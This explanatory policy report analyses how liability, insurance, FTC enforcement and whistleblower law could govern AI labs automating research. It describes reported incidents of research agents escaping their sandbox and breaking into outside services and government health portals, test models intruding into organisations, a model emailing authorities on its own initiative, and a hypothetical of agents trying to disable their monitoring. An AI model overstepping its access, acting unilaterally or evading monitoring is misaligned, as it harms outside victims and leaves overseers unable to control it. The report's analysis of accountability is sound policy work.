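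The third method is plausible because in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, with individual marketing messages counted as violations. Judges can set a lower amount per violation, so the $5 billion in this example is a theoretical maximum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the breach.

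Other victims could also sue. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that the agents entered four accounts on four outside services, and used one as a relay and another to store data. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations about intrusions, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Most of these victims probably lost too little to justify a long case on their own.

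### A government victim: the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents took non-public data from Australian government websites, reportedly including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The California complaint also mentions intrusions into foreign government databases that store sensitive health information.

The Australian government could claim the cost of repairing its own systems, much as Hugging Face could. People whose records the agents saw could sue for serious invasion of privacy, which Australian law has allowed since June 2025 without proof of financial loss. That avoids the problem of economic loss, but they would have to show that OpenAI acted intentionally or recklessly, so its state of mind would again be in dispute.

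An Australian court could probably hear the case because the harm occurred there. California courts usually enforce foreign judgments for compensation but not foreign fines, so if OpenAI refused to pay, damages would be easier to enforce there than a fine. A government can also pressure a lab without suing, for example by cancelling contracts or passing stricter laws. These measures would probably work faster than a lawsuit, but they would not compensate the patients.

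### Why liability barely reaches the research itself

All these claims depend on an intrusion or a misleading statement. If OpenAI's agents had stayed in their sandbox and doubled the speed of OpenAI's research, no one would have had grounds to sue. Faster progress may make everyone less safe, but it doesn't injure any particular person whom a court could compensate. California's complaint mentions recursive self-improvement as a reason for better safeguards but does not treat the acceleration as a legal wrong.

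A person harmed by a released product can identify the product and describe the injury, but nobody is in that position with an internal experiment. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, a named individual accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence over a released product.

Harm may come much later, through a successor model. Suppose a lab's agents discover a training method in 2026 and the lab uses it to build a model in 2027. That model helps to build a second one, which a criminal uses to attack a hospital in 2028. The hospital might sue over the second model's safeguards, but it would struggle to show that the 2026 discovery legally caused its loss, because two models and a crime came in between. If the lab expected to be liable for its own later models, it would still have a reason to think ahead about them, but not about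 what a rival might do with the same method.

The economic loss rule reduces the incentive further, because a lab would pay for only part of the harm it caused. If its runaway agents disabled a cloud service for a day, the provider might recover its repair costs, but thousands of shops that lost a day's sales probably could not recover those losses in negligence.

Plaintiffs also depend on evidence that the lab holds. Anthropic found in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and two of the three had not noticed. Those two could not have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet. Courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, but only after somebody knows enough to sue. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California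 says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

Finally, courts are slow. A California nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Even if a case took only three years, a developer could finish about a dozen three-month training runs before it ended. A court can issue a temporary injunction sooner, but only for an urgent reason.

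In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, claiming that they knowingly released a product that facilitates self-harm and violence (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). In September, it asked the court for an injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Such an order would affect research directly. But judges usually tailor an injunction to the harm in the case, and a ban on new models goes far beyond the harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users.

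Tort law does well on one test of enforceability, because victims bring the cases themselves and the authorities do not have to monitor anyone. Labs also find it hard to escape liability by moving, since a court where the damage occurred can often hear the claim. But tort law does badly on two other tests, visibility and timing.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Even perfect courts could not make a company pay more than it has. If a catastrophe costs $10 trillion and the firm responsible is worth $1 trillion, the firm would pay for at most a tenth of the harm.

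This affects which precautions a firm has reason to buy. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, and a $20 billion precaution would halve it. The precaution would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $5 billion, so a firm that considered only its liability would not buy it. An extreme catastrophe might also leave no courts to enforce liability.

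Liability works much better for damage that a company can afford to pay for. A lab worth $1 trillion can pay in full for a $10 million hack or a $10 billion power cut. If the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents, fear of ordinary lawsuits will also help prevent catastrophe. Better sandboxes probably prevent both kinds. Slower research might not reduce small accidents, so lawsuits give labs little reason to slow down.

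### Strict liability for dangerous experiments

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. US courts already apply this to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The usual test is roughly whether the activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Strict liability could reduce the amount of risky research a lab does, as well as make the lab more careful. Suppose a hacking test is worth $1 million to a lab. Even with every reasonable precaution, the test has a 1% chance of causing $200 million in harm to outsiders, or $2 million on average. Under negligence law, the careful lab owes nothing, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it expects to lose $1 million overall and doesn't run the test.

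Critics of strict liability object that AI, unlike dynamite in a city, is in common use and brings large benefits. Strict liability for all AI development would also burden small developers who could not survive one large claim. Both objections are weaker against a narrow rule that covers only tests of offensive hacking with the safeguards off. But a narrow rule would not cover most automated research, and even a broad one would require a plaintiff with a recoverable loss.

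### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed making labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because the damages could exceed what a company can pay. When a smaller accident shows that a lab took such a risk, a court would add punitive damages to cover the expected harm beyond what the lab could pay after a catastrophe.

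In the example above, $9 trillion of the $10 trillion in damages would go unpaid. If the conduct behind a near miss had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, the punitive award would be $90 million, the expected value of the unpaid damages. If only half of such near misses led to a judgment, the award would have to double. Labs would then pay for catastrophic risk while they still had the money.

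The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If an expert puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead, the award rises to $900 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

The Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If Hugging Face lost $1 million, that would allow about $9 million, a tenth of the award in the example. The Court had earlier upheld a $10 million punitive award in a case with only $19,000 in compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would exclude most victims of a future catastrophe.

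California also requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages. Weil would drop this kind of requirement for catastrophic AI risk. A legislature could drop it, but could not override the Supreme Court's limits.

Awards this large would also give labs even more reason to hide near misses, so Weil's proposal would need both a strict duty to report and auditors who could find concealed incidents.

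### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could require labs to carry liability insurance, as many places do for drivers. Victims would be more likely to get paid, and insurers would have a reason to inspect labs and charge careless ones more. Those higher premiums would affect a lab's decisions before any accident.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance, currently about $500 million for each site, and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. In return, Congress capped the industry's liability, which critics regard as a subsidy. A fund of the same size for AI would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

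Insurers would also find the risk hard to price. They have decades of data on car crashes but almost none on escaped agents, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their policies. Compulsory insurance might still work for medium-sized losses, with a coverage limit that rises as insurers learn more.

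### Liability bills and SB 813

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs. It would help users such as the plaintiff in the *Lines* case more than Hugging Face, which was not using an OpenAI product when the agents attacked. Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work.

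Another Senate proposal would require AI companies to show they have taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the commerce secretary demand evidence, according to a September explainer published by CNA, a Singapore broadcaster. This duty of care could apply before anyone was hurt, so it resembles regulation more than tort law. Interest in liability may grow in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues note that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules in November.

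An early draft of SB 813, the law that set up California's framework for independent verification, would have given developers with a certified model some protection against claims for injury or property damage. This would have rewarded labs for accepting audits, but a weak auditor could then have sold legal protection cheaply. Audits can affect a negligence case even without such a clause. A lab could use a good report as evidence of reasonable care, and a plaintiff could use a warning the lab ignored as evidence of negligence.

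A company's records may matter as much as its precautions. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment and who approved it before they switch off a safeguard, because a documented analysis can help defeat a claim of recklessness. Keeping these records may make managers think harder about the risks, or it may only improve the paperwork.

### The Federal Trade Commission and safety claims

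The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without an injured plaintiff. It can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, for example by hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

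If a lab told customers that it constantly monitored its tests when it did not, the FTC could argue that the lab misled them about something important. The FTC would not have to prove that a particular agent caused a particular loss. However, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it normally gets an order first, then seeks penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

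An FTC order can last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. In 2021 the FTC made a photo app company delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A similar order could cost an AI lab far more than a fine, but the FTC would need to connect the model to the deception. That connection is weaker when a lab makes false claims about how it tests a model than when it misuses the data that trained it.

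The FTC's power to police deception also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a lab that says nothing about its internal research is hard to accuse of lying about it. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. Officials can compare the framework with what the company does, though they will often need an employee to tell them where the two differ.

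## Insiders as enforcers: from OpenAI's exit agreements to whistleblower law

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing valuable equity if they criticised the company or refused to promise that they never would.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

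Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". In the same statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that the company had never taken any back and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then reported that he had signed corporate documents in 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may not have read them closely. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, it could silence people, because few employees would risk losing $2 million.

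On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the agreement also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that some prominent safety researchers had never received the message. No public evidence supports this, but anyone still bound by a secret agreement could not have said so.

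In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit terms. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that required staff to give up such rewards. No SEC penalty against OpenAI is publicly known.

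### What the law protects now

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Most federal and state laws protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this their main complaint in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

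SB 53, the California law that also makes labs report safety incidents, goes a little further by barring frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. But the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds tools for research agents may not qualify.

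A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, but the law does not mention journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, a term with the same high threshold here as in the law's rules on incidents.
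- The company has broken SB 53 itself.

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, according to Mondaq's summary for company lawyers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. This may be the law's most useful provision for a problem that managers would rather ignore, because directors who have been shown the reports can hardly claim ignorance.

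An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. This helps employees considerably, because the company usually holds the documents that show why it acted.

The EU has a more open channel. In November 2025 its AI Office launched an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches through their work. It also protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or who have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. An employee in San Francisco could use the tool, but would have trouble using European law against a California employer.

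### The bill in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their jobs. It would protect them when they report an AI-related violation of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

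A whistleblower could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with the authority to act. Whistleblowers who turned out to be wrong would still be protected if their belief was honest and reasonable. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could then sue the employer before a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay. No contract, including one like OpenAI's old exit agreement, could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

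Supporters have tried several ways to pass the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence act. In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but the bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version had been in committee since May 2025 without a session to amend and vote on it, Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November. The whistleblower bill, like the distillation bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it or adds its text to the defence act.

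### Reporting fast but lawful automation

A hypothetical engineer maintains research agents at a California lab. Over three months, she sees the agents' share of completed research tasks rise from 30% to 85%, and the time the lab needs to double its training efficiency falls from eight months to two. No agent has escaped, and the lab's public framework and confidential summaries are accurate. She thinks the government should know how fast the research is moving.

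| Law | What she would need to believe | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Probably not, and she may not be a covered employee |
| California's general whistleblower law | A violation of law | No |
| New York's labour law | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Arguably, if she worked in New York |
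| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of EU law, such as the AI Act | No, unless the lab broke a rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A violation, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Arguably |

IFP notes that SB 53 could protect employees who report concerns about automated research if they reasonably believe the work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An engineer with evidence that research is accelerating would have to connect it to a particular disaster.

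The federal bill would lower the level of harm she has to fear. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a law for federal employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet that standard. Teresa Chambers, who headed the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that her force was too small to keep people safe. A federal appeals court ruled in her favour in 2010. In such cases, courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be.

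Chambers could point to a busy road with too few patrols and a rise in accidents. The engineer's case is weaker on the first two factors, because any harm would probably come through a later model that nobody has built yet. It would be stronger if the agents had already tried to disable their monitoring, or if the lab had cut its safety tests to keep up with their work. The lab could still argue that it had responded properly, and a judge would have few standards for deciding whether it had.

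Congress could protect people who report a large change in the pace of automated research, without requiring proof of danger, or it could make labs report that pace to officials. Hiding an acceleration would then be illegal, and ordinary whistleblower protection would cover anyone who exposed it. California's November proposal would make developers disclose the compute they use to automate research, so the same protection would cover anyone who exposed false or missing figures.

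### A shrinking circle of witnesses

Even good legal protection is useless if nobody who knows what is happening decides to speak. Suppose each informed person has a 0.5% chance of reporting a serious problem, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is

1 − 0.995^n

The chance that at least one person reports is about 92% with 500 people but 9.5% with 20. To restore the 92% chance, each of the 20 would have to be about 24 times as likely to report. A lab that automates most of its research may need far fewer people who understand the whole project, so this source of information would weaken just as officials needed it more.

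The 0.5% figure is invented, and people do not decide independently whether to report. They share managers, hear the same reassurances and watch what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the workplace deters everyone, and otherwise each person has a 1% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 500 people reports falls to about 50%. For 20 people it hardly changes, at 9%. A report from a large group is therefore less likely than the simple formula predicts, though still much more likely than one from a small group.

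The people who remain may also be less inclined to speak out, because labs will probably keep senior staff with valuable equity and close ties to management. Security rules that limit who knows a secret protect labs against spies, but they further reduce the number of people who could disclose it.

AI agents could offset some of this loss. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes emailed the authorities or journalists after finding evidence of serious fraud in a made-up company. But Anthropic treated this behaviour as risky, partly because a model can misread incomplete evidence. A lab can also train its agents not to do it. Officials could get more reliable help from outside auditors and embedded evaluators, who would know about the company's work but not report to its managers.

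### How often insiders reveal wrongdoing

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests the 92% figure is optimistic. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than auditors at 10% or the SEC at 7%.

Those figures cover only frauds that came to light. In a later paper, the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally do. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, because these companies had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny. They then compared the frauds found at these companies with those found elsewhere. If employees reveal 17% of the third that comes to light, they expose roughly 6% of all frauds, though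 the two studies count fraud differently. The comparison with a lab is also imperfect, because usually far fewer than 500 people know about a fraud.

Money seems to make a large difference to whether employees expose fraud. The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees of health-care companies have a better chance of such a reward because those companies do a lot of business with the government. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% in industries where rewards were less likely. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, since health care also differs in other ways, such as having many professionals with their own ethical duties. Legal protection against retaliation seemed to do less. Employees' share of cases did not rise after Congress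 strengthened that protection in 2002, though the study included few later cases.

Critics worry that whistleblower rewards attract worthless claims. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in 2021 by comparing False Claims Act lawsuits filed when whistleblowers had stronger or weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations and a larger share of lawsuits ending in settlement. The last two results would be surprising if most of the extra claims were baseless.

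The federal AI bill offers whistleblowers no rewards, and copying the SEC's programme would not be enough. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. If a report had a one-in-five chance of leading to a penalty, someone with $2 million to lose would need a $10 million reward to break even. At a 30% share, that would require a fine of about $33 million.

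An insider promised a share of any fine also gets nothing when the company has broken no law. A government that wanted to learn about lawful automation would have to pay insiders from public funds, perhaps a fixed sum for information that officials had verified and did not already have. It would have to decide in advance what information was worth buying.

### Leaks, false alarms and retaliation

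Whistleblowing can spread secrets that labs are trying to protect. The engineer could tell officials that the time to double training efficiency had fallen to two months without explaining how the lab did it. But they might not believe her without experiment records, which could help a competitor if they leaked. Reporting to a confidential office with technically skilled staff is therefore safer than writing to a journalist, provided the office is well protected.

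Federal trade-secret law lets people disclose secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exemption would not help the engineer if her lab was acting legally. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects only a "lawful act", so it may not fill this gap. Congress could fix the problem by extending the exemption to any report that the Act covers.

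Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to separate a warning from a leak. Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the company's safety team, had sent its board a memo about weak defences against foreign spies, and says the company reprimanded him for it. By his account, OpenAI later fired him for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers. The company denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. The federal bill would probably have protected him for sending the memo, since it concerned possible theft, but not for sharing the planning document.

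False alarms are a smaller problem. An engineer may mistake one team's good month for a general acceleration, especially in a lab that keeps its teams apart. Officials can check such a claim against compute records before they act. If 10,000 employees sent one mistaken report per 100 people each year, officials would receive about two a week. A public programme with rewards would attract more. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, though two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

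Retaliation is harder to deal with. In the cases Dyck and his colleagues studied, 82% of the employees whose names were public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees reported more workplace safety violations when unemployment benefits were more generous, which suggests that fear of losing an income keeps people quiet.

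The reason for a dismissal is often disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She denies this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The federal bill would use the same "contributing factor" test as SB 53. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under a financial whistleblower law with this test need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

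The Labor Department would still have 180 days to decide such a case, enough time for a lab to complete two three-month training runs. An employee reinstated after a year would return to a very different lab, and colleagues may have concluded in the meantime that reporting is risky.

### Open dissent

Some employees criticise their industry in public without revealing secrets. All the current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which prompted IFP's proposal for conditional limits, drew over 1,300 signatures from lab employees, far more than the earlier letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories claimed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that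 this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down was a good way to address those risks.

A company can't easily retaliate against so many people, and their jobs give the first claim some weight. But the letter offers no specific evidence for any of its three claims, as IFP points out. Confidentiality may partly explain this, since the best evidence would be internal figures that employees cannot publish. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of staff agreed, or how many of the signatories worked on automated research.

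In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up money he would have earned by staying. That makes it more likely that he was sincere, though not that he is right.

A resignation can also remove one of the people most likely to report a later problem. Suppose that, among the 20 informed people in the earlier example, two worried researchers each have a 4% chance of reporting it and the other 18 each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one of them reports it is still about 9.5%. If the two researchers resign in protest before the problem arises, the chance falls to less than 2%. They can still criticise the company from outside, but they no longer see what its agents are doing.
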